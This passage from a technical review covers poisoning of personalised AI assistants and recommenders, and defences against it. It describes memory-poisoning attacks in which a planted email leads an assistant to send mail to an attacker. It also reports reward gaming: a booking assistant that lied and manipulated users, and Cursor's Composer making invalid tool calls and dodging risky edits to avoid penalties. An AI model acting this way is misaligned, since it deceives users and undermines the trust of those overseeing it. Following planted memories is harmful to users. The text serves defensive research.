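The researchers also tried having a second model reject harmful conversations before training. This stopped the booking assistant from lying about bookings, but the assistant then learned to talk people out of wanting to travel. Adding training examples of harmless behaviour rarely helped much. The users were simulated, and the researchers wrote some of them to be gullible, so the experiments can't show how often real people would reward manipulation. But an assistant can learn to manipulate even if only some users reward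 it, as long as the conversation contains some clue to who they are. If the assistant keeps notes on each user, those notes provide many such clues.

Cursor has since reported a milder version of the same problem in a live product. At first it discarded training examples in which its model, Composer, had made an invalid request to a tool. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then wasn't penalised for failing. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since the reward penalised bad code but not code it hadn't written. The share of responses containing edits would have fallen sharply if Cursor hadn't noticed this through its monitoring and changed the reward.

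Jackson and colleagues argue that live training also makes such tricks easier to catch, because real users trying to get something done will complain. This is plausible for a programmer whose code hasn't changed, but less convincing for flattery, which the user may enjoy.

### Memories planted by strangers

An attacker who wants to influence one person's assistant can target its notes instead of the shared model. As in the spam-filter attacks, the attacker may only need to send the victim something. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) studied assistants that read a user's email, manage a calendar and save what they learn.

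The GhostWriter attack has two phases. In the first, the attacker sends an ordinary-looking email containing false information or a hidden instruction, and the assistant saves it along with everything else. In the second, the user makes a related request, and the software retrieves the saved item and adds it to the model's input. For example, an email might claim that a colleague has a new email address. If the user asks the assistant to write to that colleague, even weeks later, the message goes to the attacker.

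The attacker never directly accesses the assistant's memory or the user's account. Torres and colleagues tested five assistant designs with four language models. On average, the false information entered memory about 98% of the time, and about 60% of the attacks affected the assistant's behaviour. The false information was usually saved because these designs tend to save nearly everything they process. Fewer attacks affected behaviour because the attacker cannot control what the user will ask, although a message worded like a likely request is more likely to be retrieved.

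A colleague or supplier can write a more convincing message than a stranger because they know the names of people and projects. They may also have a long record of genuine email, so a filter that relies on sender reputation would offer little protection.

Torres and colleagues also built a defence called AM-Sentry. One part controls what the assistant may save, at one of three levels of strictness, and an optional second part checks each memory before the model uses it. They report that AM-Sentry greatly reduced the attack's success while making the assistant only slightly less useful. Checking at both points makes sense because an item such as a changed address can look harmless when it arrives and become dangerous only when the assistant is about to send something confidential.

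The delay also makes testing difficult. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, written by one of the study's researchers, describes 2,614 simulated attacks on assistants with memory. Some worked through slow drift, and others took effect only after a particular request. Tests that examined one step at a time could miss both kinds until the harm appeared.

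So far this is mostly a laboratory problem. A security specialist quoted in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* said attackers weren't yet using the technique widely. Few victims would be able to report it, though, because someone whose email went to the wrong address might blame an ordinary mistake.

### Harmful notes from ordinary conversations

An assistant can also save a harmful note without being attacked. Suppose a user in a hurry tells the assistant to send a routine email without asking for approval. The assistant might record that this user doesn't want to approve emails, and apply that rule months later to a message that matters. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, call this unintended long-term state poisoning.

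Xu and colleagues built a benchmark called ULSPB to measure it. It has 350 simulated conversations in English and Chinese, of which 70 are routine and have 24 turns each. The other 280 are the same conversations with one malicious item added, such as a false note from a tool. They ran all the conversations on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that keeps its memory, instructions and user profile in text files. They reset these files after every conversation.

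The benchmark scores the changes to these files and not the assistant's later actions. It gives each changed file three marks from 0 to 3, according to whether the new text weakens the need for permission (A), widens the use of tools (T) or lets the assistant act with less supervision (U). The file's harm score is

weight × (A + T + U) / 3

The weight is 3 for long-term memory and core instructions, 2 for the user's profile and the assistant's identity, and 1 for short-term notes. A conversation's harm score is the sum of the scores of all changed files. If a conversation changes only the long-term memory file, with marks of 2, 1 and 2, its harm score is 5.

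The table shows the average scores with four language models. The last column is for StateGuard, a defence that Xu and colleagues also developed.

| Model | Routine conversations | Most harmful type of added item | All conversations | All conversations, with StateGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 4.52 | 4.64 | 4.42 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.47 | 5.96 | 5.53 | 0.05 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6.66 | 7.06 | 6.42 | 0.14 |
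| Grok 4.20 | 3.90 | 4.96 | 4.35 | 0.03 |

Routine conversations did nearly as much harm as those with a malicious item. For every model except Grok, the difference was smaller than the standard deviation of the scores. Each conversation with a malicious item also contains the whole routine conversation, so most of its score would probably have arisen without the attack. The risky text appeared mainly in the memory files, often as a rule about what to do by default.

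These scores may overstate the danger in ordinary use. GPT-5.4 wrote the conversations, and Xu and colleagues organised them around patterns likely to cause trouble, such as the gradual loss of confirmation steps. In a separate test, which used 50 routine conversations built from real chatbot exchanges, the harm scores were lower but still well above zero. Seven people judged 40 of the file changes. The scoring caught 87% of the changes that most judges considered risky, but it often flagged changes they considered minor.

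StateGuard examines the changes after each conversation and reverses those that look dangerous. In its strongest form, three language models vote on each change, with instructions to check specifically for issues of permission, tools and supervision. This costs less than half a cent per conversation. A simpler filter, which flagged text that a language model rated as improbable, missed at least 90% of the risky changes because they were written in ordinary, fluent language.

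StateGuard's error rates are more informative than its near-zero scores, because an assistant that saved nothing would also score zero. StateGuard missed 4% to 5% of risky changes and wrongly reversed 49% to 61% of harmless ones. Suppose an assistant writes 100 harmless notes and 10 risky ones. At a false alarm rate of 59%, StateGuard would remove nine or ten of the risky notes and 59 of the harmless ones, so the assistant would lose more than half of what it had usefully learned.

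Xu and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm doubtful changes instead of reversing them automatically. In the same illustration, the user would face nearly 70 questions, most of them about harmless notes, and might soon approve everything without reading. An operator could ask only about notes that give the assistant more freedom to act, and leave the user to correct minor errors later, such as a wrong note about a favourite restaurant.

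### Who is affected, and who would notice

The two parts of an assistant fail in different ways:

| | Shared parameters | Per-user notes |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Anyone who asks about the affected subject | One user, and people the assistant deals with for that user |
| Persistence | Until the company restores an older version or retraining removes the effect | Until someone deletes the note and whatever it came from |
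| Visibility to the user | Only through the assistant's answers | Readable, if the product shows its notes |

A change that affects more users isn't always easier to notice. The change to GPT-4o affected everyone's conversations, and OpenAI knew within days. If a model learned to omit a security check in one kind of program, that change would also be in the shared parameters, but only some programmers would receive the flawed code, and few of them would have a reason to compare answers. A false note affects one person, who could in principle find it by reading a file. Muse has a file browser, but hourly updates to a profile would soon produce more text than most people care to check.

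Deleting a note may not be enough either. According to Business Today, TIME found that when a user asks Muse to forget something, the original message containing it can remain, and that Muse is instructed not to draw attention to this. If the nightly analysis reads that message again, it could recreate the same false note.

Information can also pass from the per-user part to the shared one. Meta says that a user's files aren't shared with other Muse agents, but Muse's instructions allow agents to share lessons, including which kinds of nudges persuade people, with identifying details removed. A false lesson planted in one user's notes might reach other users this way. Removing identifying details protects the first user's privacy, but it doesn't filter out false lessons, and it makes them harder to trace to the account they came from.

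## Limiting how far any account can move the model

Applying the same rules to every account lets an operator limit the harm from false feedback before detecting any of it. These rules restrict enthusiasts and people with unusual tastes as much as attackers, so each one also disadvantages some honest users.

### Shrinkage in one user's component

Someone who hijacks an account, or plants false feedback in its history, first has to overcome the shrinkage. Suppose a listener's weight for a category of music starts at 0.2. The listener has skipped 20 songs of that kind, and each skip counts as a response of 0. An attacker then adds k false responses of 1. If the strength of the shrinkage is λ, the listener's weight becomes

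w = (0.2λ + k) / (λ + 20 + k)

The weight passes 0.5 once k is greater than 20 + 0.6λ. That takes 27 false responses if λ is 10, and 81 if λ is 100. The 20 comes from the listener's own skips. A new account has none, so with λ at 10 its weight would pass 0.5 after 7 false responses.

Shrinkage slows a real change of taste as much as it slows an attack. A listener who has come to like the category has to give 27 positive responses at the lower setting, or 81 at the higher one, before the weight passes 0.5. At five songs a day, that takes less than a week or more than two weeks, respectively. A forgetting factor like LinkedIn's would make the old skips count for less, but it would help an attacker as much as the listener.

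Strong shrinkage also ties the listener more closely to the shared part of the model, which protects the listener only if that part is sound.

### What one account can do to the shared part

If a system fits the shared and per-user parts together, shrinkage also limits how far one account can move the shared part. This is easiest to see with a single shared number g and a personal correction v for each account. An account gives n labels y, whose average is ȳ. Training chooses g and all the corrections to minimise the total, over all accounts, of

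Σ(y − g − v)² + λv²

where the sum runs over the account's own labels. For any given g, the best correction is

v = n(ȳ − g) / (n + λ)

The correction therefore explains a fraction n/(n + λ) of the difference between this account and the shared value. Putting it back into the total gives the account's contribution as

nλ/(n + λ) × (ȳ − g)² + a term that doesn't depend on g

The best g is then a weighted average of all the accounts' averages, in which an account that gives n labels has weight nλ/(n + λ). Its weight would be n without personal corrections. The corrections keep the weight below λ, however many labels the account gives, and barely change it when n is much smaller than λ.

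Suppose 1,000,000 honest users give 10 labels each, and an attacker's 10,000 fake accounts give 1,000 each. Each side supplies 10 million labels, so the attacker has half the influence if every label counts equally. In joint training with λ = 10, each honest account has a weight of 5 and each fake one has a weight of 9.9, so the attacker's share of the influence falls to about 1.9%.

A simple cap on labels has nearly the same effect. The table shows the attacker's share of the influence under several rules.

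| Rule | 10,000 false accounts | 100,000 false accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Every label counts equally | 50% | 91% |
| Joint training with λ at 10 | 1.9% | 16.5% |
| At most 20 labels per account | 2.0% | 16.7% |
| At most one label per account | 1.0% | 9.1% |

Any of these limits is far better than none, but once one is in place, the number of accounts an attacker controls matters most. Even with a limit of one label per account, which would discard 90% of the honest feedback, an attacker with 100,000 accounts would have 9.1% of the influence.

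These shares assume that all million users help set the number. If only 1,000 honest people have rated a song, 10,000 false accounts with one label each would have 91% of the influence on it. Caps therefore protect popular items much better than obscure ones.

Joint training automatically gives less weight to each additional label from the same account. With λ at 10, an account's first label adds 0.91 to the account's weight, its eleventh adds 0.24 and its thousandth about 0.0001. As an alternative to a fixed cap, Bursztein similarly suggests making each label count for less as the user reports more examples. He also advises preventing a small group of internet addresses from supplying a large part of the training data.

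The discount disappears if engineers fit the shared part separately. Gmail's Priority Inbox updated its global weights that way. A low C limited the effect of each message, but a user with many messages could still have a large total effect. Such a system needs an explicit cap on each user's total effect.

### What a cap costs

Discounting feedback from people who give a lot of it can be statistically sound even when everyone is honest. Cummings, Feldman and colleagues (2023), in *Mean Estimation with User-level Privacy under Data Heterogeneity*, studied how to estimate an average rate, such as how often people click on an advertisement, when people differ and some supply far more data than others. Without a privacy requirement, the best weighted average is about as accurate as one that uses at most 1/σ² responses from each person, where σ is the standard deviation of people's individual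 rates. That limit is 100 responses per person if σ is 0.1, and 25 if σ is 0.2. Further responses mostly add information about that one person, which belongs in the per-user part.

This result assumes that people's tastes are unrelated to how much feedback they give. If people who listen all day prefer different music from people who listen for an hour a week, a cap moves the shared part of the model towards the tastes of the occasional listeners, which might suit some services. Heavy users also supply much of the feedback on obscure items, so a tight cap probably makes the model learn about those items more slowly.

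### Yahoo's hybrid filter

Joint training produced the 30% cut in spam that Attenberg and colleagues measured on real mail at Yahoo in 2009. Their hybrid filter uses each word twice, once alone and once joined to the recipient's ID. The word "viagra" can therefore count as a sign of spam in general but as a sign of legitimate mail in Barney's inbox. Training sets the general and per-recipient weights at the same time.

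With 400,000 users and 40 million different words, 16 trillion user-word pairs are possible. Attenberg and colleagues used a hash function to assign each pair to one of a fixed number of slots, and stored one weight per slot. The 30% improvement required about four million slots. With far fewer, more unrelated words and users shared the same slots, so the most active users gained at the expense of people who labelled little.

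Attenberg and colleagues ran a separate test on 75,419 public emails from a single mail server. They treated 20% or 40% of the recipients as malicious and labeled those recipients' emails at random. The random labels harmed both the hybrid filter and the shared filter alone, but with enough slots the hybrid did clearly better.

The test's designers chose random labels because they considered them harder to handle than consistently wrong ones, which a personal filter could learn to reverse. That is a good argument about the malicious user's own filter, but consistently wrong labels are harder for the shared weights to handle. The sum of 1,000 random labels, each +1 or −1, will usually be within a few dozen of zero, whereas 1,000 accounts voting "not spam" (+1) in concert produce a total of 1,000. The test shows that joint training copes with careless labelling, but it provides little evidence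 about a coordinated campaign.

### Extreme values

An account with a limited weight can still move g anywhere if its ȳ is large enough, because in the derivation above, the account's pull on g is its weight multiplied by the distance between ȳ and g.

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, tested a system for recognising handwritten digits with one attacker and 10 honest participants, who had 6,000 images each. The attacker wanted the shared model to read every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2 and so on. With a squared penalty like λv², the attack succeeded, and so did a version that used only 2,000 falsely labelled images. The attack failed when they replaced the squared penalty with an unsquared one, λ|v|.

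The slope of the penalty determines how hard an account pulls on the shared model. The slope of λv² grows with v, so an account pulls harder the further its own model is from the shared one. The slope of λ|v| has a constant magnitude of λ, so no account can pull harder than that, however extreme its data.

For linear regression, Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that under a squared penalty, one false example can move the shared model to any target if the attacker can make its numbers large enough. An attacker restricted to numbers of ordinary size would need a quantity of examples that grows with the square of the number of users, which is on the order of a trillion for a service with a million users. Limiting both the size of each value and the number of labels per account would therefore block both versions of the attack.

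### Starting values that resist false accounts

The starting value for new users needs the same kind of protection. In the earlier illustration, 1% of accounts raised it from 0.10 to 0.149. If the service had clipped every weight to at most 1, they would have raised it to only 0.109.

A median gives more protection. If the honest weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, false accounts raise the median from 0.10 to about 0.103. If 10% of the accounts were false, the median would rise to about 0.13, compared with 0.19 for the clipped average and 0.59 for the ordinary average.

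Both methods lose some information from honest users. Clipping understates strong tastes, and the median can leave out the tastes of a large minority altogether. For example, if 60% of listeners have a weight of 0 for jazz and 40% have a weight of 0.5, the average is 0.2 but the median is 0, so a new listener would start with no preference for jazz.

*Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning* (Duan and Wang, 2022) uses a compromise called a Huber estimate. It treats weights near the centre as an average would, but counts any weight beyond a set distance as if it were at that distance. With the distance set to 0.5, the starting value in the illustration would be about 0.105. The Huber estimate follows from the unsquared penalty, so the same change to the training fixes the starting value and limits each account's influence.

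Their method also keeps each person's estimate within that distance of the average of that person's data, so the result is never much worse than learning from that data alone, even if the shared centre is badly wrong. If a small fraction of accounts supply arbitrary data, the error they add for everyone else is at most roughly proportional to that fraction.

When people supply different amounts of data, one of Duan and Wang's recommended settings lets an account's maximum pull on the centre grow with the square root of its number of labels. An account with 1,000 labels could then pull ten times as hard as one with 10, so the operator of a service open to attackers would still need to cap the number of labels per account.

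### How much to share when some participants are hostile

Strong shrinkage was the better choice in the first example in this section because the false feedback was in the listener's own history. If the false feedback is in the shared part, strong shrinkage spreads it to everyone. The best amount of shrinkage depends on which kind of false feedback is the larger danger.

Most theory on this question concerns *federated learning*, in which participants such as phones or hospitals keep their own data and send only model updates to a central server. It also applies to services that collect feedback directly. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that, for simple models such as linear and logistic regression, an attacker who can only supply false data can do as much damage as one who sends false updates.

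Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients*, worked out how much each honest participant should rely on the others. In their simplest case, each person wants to estimate their own average from m noisy observations. The person combines their own data, with weight 1 − s, and a robust average of everyone's data, with weight s. With many participants, the value of s that minimises their bound on the error is

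s = V / ((1 + κ)V + D² + κΔ²)

V is the noise in the person's own average, the variance of one observation divided by m. D is the distance between this person's true average and the honest participants' average, and Δ² is the mean of D² over all honest participants. κ measures how far attackers can shift the robust average, and with a good method it is roughly proportional to their share of the participants.

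With no attackers, κ is zero and the formula becomes V/(V + D²). This is ordinary shrinkage, in which people with little data or typical tastes rely more on everyone else's data. Attackers increase κ and lower the best s, especially when honest people differ a lot, because false data is then harder to distinguish from real differences.

In one of their simulations, 600 participants had 20 observations each. The formula gives a best s of 0.74 with no attackers, 0.59 with 100 and 0.49 with 150. With 150 attackers, using the best s halved the error compared with using only each participant's own data. If only 1% of participants were attackers, the best s would fall from 0.74 to 0.73. An operator who expects few false accounts and uses a robust average therefore has little reason to separate users further because of them.

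Allouah and colleagues found that, for models that sort things into two classes, sharing stops being worthwhile when a person's data differs from everyone else's by more than about √(P/m), where P measures the model's complexity and m is the number of examples the person has. For a model with P of 100, this threshold is 0.5 for a person with 400 examples and 0.1 for one with 10,000. Below the threshold, once the best amount of sharing is less than complete, it falls in proportion to the fraction of attackers.

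Tests with 20 participants supported this. When 9 of them were hostile, complete sharing gave less than 50% accuracy, even with a state-of-the-art robust average. Partial sharing worked best when 3 or 6 were hostile and each participant had little data. These proportions of attackers are much larger than the 1% in the illustrations here.

*Generalization Error Analysis for Attack-Free and Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Learning with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It recommends cooperating despite attackers when honest participants' data differ greatly and each has only a little. The conclusions probably differ because the paper's goal is a model that works on everyone's data, which can't learn enough from one person's data, whereas a per-user component only has to work for its owner.

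Dividing the model into shared features and personal weights makes sharing safer. Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026) studied a design of this kind, similar to that of Velox, in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*. Each participant first fits their own weights and then sends an update for the shared features only, which the server combines with others using a robust average. Once the personal weights have accounted for people's differences, honest updates to the features mostly agree, so false ones stand out more. Toso and colleagues proved that the error caused by user differences then fades with more training and data. With a single model for everyone, some of that error remains however much data there is.

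The two image experiments had 50 honest and 5 hostile participants in each round. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, dividing the model raised accuracy by 38 to 42 percentage points over a single robust model. Some of this gain would probably have appeared without any attack, because each participant had only two of the ten kinds of picture, which makes the task much easier for a personal model. On handwritten characters, the gain was 19 to 22 points. A third experiment predicted exam scores at 139 schools, where the differences arose naturally. With 20 honest and 5 hostile participants in each round, dividing the model reduced the error by 3.5% to 17.7%.

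The proof assumes that one set of features suits every honest user and that training starts close to the right answer. Tian and Gu (2023) relaxed the first assumption for linear models in *Learning from Similar Linear Representations*. Their methods allow users' features to be similar without being identical, and always do at least as well as learning from each user's data alone. They do better when the features are similar enough and few participants are outliers.

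Robust averages can discard input from honest people with unusual views, a problem that these accuracy figures may not show. A trimmed mean, for example, drops the highest and lowest values, some of which come from such people. Farhadkhani and colleagues argue that on contested subjects, such as which posts count as hate speech, discarding outliers can mean ignoring minorities. Personal weights reduce this problem because they preserve each person's preferences even when the shared part of the model doesn't reflect them, but they can't remove it when a service must make a single decision for everyone.

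### Making accounts scarce

Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that no method of combining feedback can protect a shared model if at least half the accounts are false. With fewer false accounts, every method has a worst-case error of at least the ratio of false to honest accounts, multiplied by the largest difference between two honest users' preferred models. With 1,000,000 honest accounts, that minimum is 1% of the largest difference for 10,000 false accounts and 10% for 100,000.

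Requiring a phone number makes accounts more expensive, by an amount that depends on the country. University of Cambridge researchers tracked the price of getting a fake account through text-message verification in the year to July 2025. It averaged $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in the UK, $0.26 in the US, $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan. The researchers attributed the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo ID. Verifying 100,000 accounts would cost $8,000 with Russian numbers and $493,000 with Japanese ones. If a service accepts numbers from any country, attackers can use the cheapest. Stricter checks also exclude honest people who have no phone of their own or don't want to identify themselves.

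Limiting how much feedback an account or internet address can give in an hour also makes attacks more expensive, because the attacker needs more accounts and addresses. Bursztein says the widespread use of such limits is a major reason for the busy black market in both. These limits can also inconvenience honest people who share an address, such as students in a dormitory, and they do little against a patient attacker. In simulations by Zeng and colleagues, small batches of fake ratings with pauses between them worked as well as a single burst.

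Some services require accounts to reach a certain age before they can influence what others see. Meta lets volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts. According to its *Community Notes* page, contributors need an account that is more than six months old and in good standing, with either a verified phone number or two-factor authentication. Twitter had similar age and phone requirements for its programme, Birdwatch, and also required new contributors to earn a score of five by rating other people's notes before they could write their own.

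Recommenders could apply an account-age rule only to the shared part of the model, so that new users still get personal recommendations at once. The shared part would, however, be slow to reflect the tastes of newcomers, who may be younger or come from a country where the service has just launched.

A less strict version gives new accounts a small weight instead of none. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes this for knowledge bases that AI agents maintain. The total influence of a group of new false accounts is then their number times the minimum weight. In the earlier illustration, if new accounts counted for a tenth as much as established ones, the 100,000 false accounts would have 1.9% of the influence instead of 16.5%. *Deliberative Curation* acknowledges that a large enough group could still outweigh established contributors, and that a waiting period is a weak barrier to patient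 attackers.

### Influence that accounts have to earn

Patient attackers are less of a problem if accounts use up their influence when they do harm. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) describes an algorithm that works this way. Each time someone rates an item, the algorithm records how much the rating changes the prediction for another user. When that user later rates the same item, the algorithm can calculate whether the change made the prediction better or worse. It then limits the influence of the rater's next rating so that its potential harm never exceeds the rater's total past benefit plus a small allowance.

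To limit the total damage from n false accounts to c, the operator gives each account an allowance of c/n. An attacker can still build up credit with honest ratings, but the harm they then do can exceed the good those ratings did by no more than the allowance. This protects more strongly than the spam filter of Zheleva and colleagues, where an attacker could earn trust for months and then exploit it.

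The algorithm also partly ignores honest newcomers until they have proved useful. Resnick and Sami showed that the information lost from each honest rater is at most proportional to log(n/c), and that any equally robust method must sometimes lose about as much. With c at 1, preparing for 100,000 false accounts instead of 10,000 would raise this limit by only a quarter. But because the loss keeps growing with n, they concluded that no useful recommender can resist an unlimited number of false accounts.

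The algorithm measures only the immediate effect of a rating on a prediction, so it doesn't count the harm a false rating could do by misleading later predictions about other items. It also depends on honest users eventually rating the same items, which makes it slow to evaluate raters whose items few others have tried.

### Delaying the effect on other people

An operator can let feedback change the user's own component immediately but wait before using it in anything that affects others. In the attacks on Turkish trends, the attackers usually deleted their false posts within minutes. If Twitter had waited an hour and counted only the posts that still existed, it would have ignored most of them. The attackers could have responded by leaving their posts up, but then users and moderators would have had more time to notice them.

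Other trends took a median of 63 minutes to reach the list, so waiting another hour would have roughly doubled that time. Delay probably hurts new items most, because they depend on early feedback. Engagement with new advertisers' ads on LinkedIn rose by 1.76% when the company began updating their weights within minutes, and a long delay would lose at least part of that gain.

The operator could reduce this drawback by delaying only feedback from new accounts. But feedback from a hijacked account with years of honest history would then count immediately.

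## Telling a real change of preference from a false one

Caps and delays slow every change, real or false. An operator who could tell the two apart could act on real changes at once, but one user's feedback often doesn't contain enough information to distinguish them.

### Several explanations for the same feedback

*CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) describes an assistant that has recorded a user's preference for detailed technical explanations. In week six, it reads a sentence stating that the user now wants short summaries without code. The user may have moved into management, or may want brevity only for daily team meetings. The sentence may also be sarcasm after a long answer, or an attacker may have planted it in a document that the assistant retrieved. At that moment, the assistant cannot tell these cases apart.

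A music service has even less evidence to use, because it records only what was played. A run of nursery rhymes could mean a new baby, a joke at a party, a hijacked account or a child using a borrowed phone.

Real changes of preference can be sudden and large, so suddenness and size alone don't show that a change is false. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants named a new experience they had planned and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated them again about two weeks later. After 17.5% of the 470 experiences with complete ratings, two to five of the six preferences had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of this movement may be inconsistency in how people fill in surveys. Even so, a system that flags users whenever several preferences jump together would probably flag many honest ones.

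People also often mention what has happened to them without saying what they now want. Li and colleagues tested this with simulated users whose preferences change after events such as a promotion. Given only the relevant conversations, GPT-6 Astra chose the reply that suited the user's current preference 27% of the time, and Gemini 4 Argon 58%. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised these figures by 22 and 11 percentage points. An assistant that responds mainly to explicit statements will therefore miss many real changes. It is also easier to attack, because an attacker can explicitly state a false change.

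### A limit on rules that use only recency and source

Many memory systems decide whether to accept a change from two facts. One is recency, the time since anything last confirmed the old preference. The other is the source of the new claim, such as the user's own message or a retrieved document. Hossain and colleagues proved that any rule using only these facts must satisfy

share of false changes accepted + share of real changes rejected ≥ 1 − δ

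when it faces the worst attacker their assumptions allow. Here δ measures how far the attacker's best imitation still differs from real changes in recency and source. It is 0 if the imitation is perfect and 1 if the two never overlap. More exactly, δ is the *total variation distance*: pick any set of combinations of recency and source, and compare the share of real changes that fall in it with the share of false ones. The largest possible difference is δ.

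The proof is short. Suppose a rule accepts a share R of real changes and a share F of false ones. Its two error rates add up to F + (1 − R), or 1 − (R − F). The combinations that the rule accepts are one such set, so R − F can't be larger than δ. (Accepting some combinations at random doesn't help.)

If δ is 0.2, a rule that accepts at most 5% of false changes can accept at most 25% of real ones, so it rejects at least 75%. For example, suppose 25% of real changes and 5% of false ones are requested through a settings page, and the rest through chat. A rule that accepts only changes from the settings page reaches this limit. If it also accepted a random tenth of the changes requested through chat, the share of real changes rejected would fall from 75% to 67.5%, but the share of false changes accepted would rise from 5% to 14.5%.

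The result depends heavily on what the attacker can do. Hossain and colleagues assume that the attacker can see the visible conversation, knows how the defence works, and can choose the timing, the wording and which compromised document or tool to use, but can't impersonate a logged-in user. An attacker's false claims can still enter the user's own messages when the user pastes text from a document into the chat, because the system labels that text as the user's own. A source filter could work very well if this didn't happen.

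The theorem also covers only real changes that the user has expressed or later confirms, and false ones that come from an attacker. It doesn't cover jokes, typing errors or unspoken changes of mind, and it assumes that attacks don't alter how real changes appear, although an earlier planted message could easily affect what the user says next. 1 − δ is only a minimum, so even the best possible rule may do worse against an attacker whose strategy it doesn't know.

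Hossain and colleagues compared 480 real changes with 480 false ones on matching topics. For the one attack strategy they used, they estimated the distance at about 0.34, which means the two error rates must add up to at least about 66%. A filter that accepted only claims from the user's own messages let through 21% of the false changes and rejected 46% of the real ones. Its total error was about equal to the estimated limit, but the estimate is too rough to rule out a better rule based on recency and source.

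### What a longer history adds

The same inequality holds for a rule that uses the user's whole history, but δ then measures how well the attacker can imitate that history, which is usually harder than imitating recency and source alone. In the matched comparison, a separate classifier that used the whole history had error rates totalling about 33%, half the estimated limit for rules that use only recency and source. Two claims with the same source and the same time since the last confirmation can still differ in whether the user has switched back and forth before, or whether other evidence of a change arrived between the confirmation and the claim.

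Hossain and colleagues' system, CAPTURE, uses this history to choose among six actions: keep the old preference, add a new one, limit a preference to one setting, replace it, hold the new claim for later, or ask the user. Limiting a preference to one setting handles the user who wants brevity only in meetings. It was the most common correct action when users switched between settings, and CAPTURE chose it in 71% of those cases, compared with 4% for a simpler system that replaced old notes with new ones.

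CAPTURE also sorts preferences by how long they are likely to last. Its confidence in a lasting preference falls by about 1% a day, in a preference tied to one project by about 10%, and in a passing goal by about 40%. After nine days without contact, these basic rates leave 91%, 41% and 1% of the original confidence, so a new statement can easily replace an old passing goal. Replacing a lasting preference takes two confident statements from the user in separate sessions, or three in one session. Like shrinkage, this requirement limits the effect of a single remark.

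### Holding a claim until something confirms it

When it's unclear whether a claim is true, a system can *quarantine* it, which means storing it where it can't affect any answer. CAPTURE releases the claim if later evidence supports it and drops it after 14 days if none does. In its tests, 58% of the blocked attacks were dropped this way. But it also drops real changes that users mention once and don't return to for two weeks.

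Quarantine suits planted memories because they often can't be identified from their wording. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) points out that assistants store many of them because they look like valid facts or past experiences. It recommends recording where each memory came from, so that the system can quarantine those from untrusted sources.

A system should be careful about what it accepts as confirmation that a preference has changed. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) warns that an attacker can get past defences that look for unusual memories by planting many similar entries until they become the norm. Cryptographic signatures don't solve this, because they show which component wrote an entry but not whether the entry is true. CAPTURE doesn't let one quarantined claim confirm another, which stops the simplest version of this attack, but it remains vulnerable to patient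 attackers. Of the attacks that succeeded against it, 21% asserted a small shift repeatedly over many turns, much as a real preference might gradually change.

### Asking the user

Asking the user a question avoids the limit because the answer adds new information. Hossain and colleagues showed that asking is worthwhile when the system's chance of being wrong without asking is greater than κ + ε, where κ is how bad an interruption is relative to a mistake and ε is the chance that the user's answer is wrong. For example, if an interruption is a tenth as bad as a mistake and 8% of answers are wrong, the system should ask whenever it is more than 18% likely to be wrong.

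CAPTURE asks the user a question when its probabilities are spread widely over the six actions, up to about once every twelve turns. Without the questions, attacks succeeded 5 percentage points more often, and the system followed real changes of preference 3.6 points less often. Giving the simpler replacement system the same number of questions cut its attack success rate from 34.8% to 30.5%, so questions alone didn't make it secure.

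If an assistant can ask only a fixed number of questions, an attacker might also try to use them up with a stream of doubtful claims. Korycki and Krawczyk noted a similar risk in systems that pay people to label only some of their data, where planted changes look new and useful and so attract the scarce labels.

The theory assumes that the attacker can't influence the answer. This assumption is reasonable for a planted document but fails for a hijacked account, because the question goes to the hijacker. A child who has borrowed the user's phone may also answer it. For important changes, a service could send the question to a separate device or ask for the password again, though this would interrupt the user for longer.

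### How well CAPTURE worked

The main test used 480 simulated conversations from 96 simulated users, which Hossain and colleagues kept out of training. The conversations included real changes of preference, jokes and errors, and 192 attempts to plant false preferences. An attack counted as successful only if a later answer followed the false preference. The table compares CAPTURE with four alternatives.

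| System | Attacks that succeeded | With an attacker who adapts | Attacks by outside testers | Real changes followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours recent statements | 51.6% | not tested | 50.4% | 85.7% |
| Replaces old notes with new ones | 34.8% | 37.2% | 37.1% | 81.5% |
| Accepts only the user's own messages | 20.0% | 22.1% | 26.3% | 74.1% |
| Neural network with the same training labels | 15.9% | 27.9% | 22.5% | 82.1% |
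| CAPTURE | 11.5% | 24.7% | 18.3% | 83.5% |

CAPTURE stopped more of the ordinary attacks than the source filter and followed more real changes of preference. It also let fewer jokes and errors into its memory, 8.9% against the filter's 19.6%. The ordinary neural network came close to CAPTURE's results, so much of the gain seems to come from training on labelled examples of real and false changes. The gate that makes CAPTURE's decisions adds about 0.6 seconds to each turn.

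Instructions hidden in documents succeeded slightly less often against the source filter (4.8%) than against CAPTURE (7.0%). When the user had pasted the attacker's text into the chat, attacks succeeded 43.6% of the time against the filter and 17.5% against CAPTURE. Pasted text still accounted for about half of the successful attacks on CAPTURE.

The adaptive attacker had a copy of CAPTURE's trained model and used it to choose the wording most likely to get through. This more than doubled the attack's success rate, to 24.7%. The source filter's rate was slightly lower, at 22.1%, but the difference could be due to chance. Against this attacker, CAPTURE's remaining advantage is that it follows more real changes. Keeping the trained model secret would make the attack harder, but an operator probably shouldn't rely on that.

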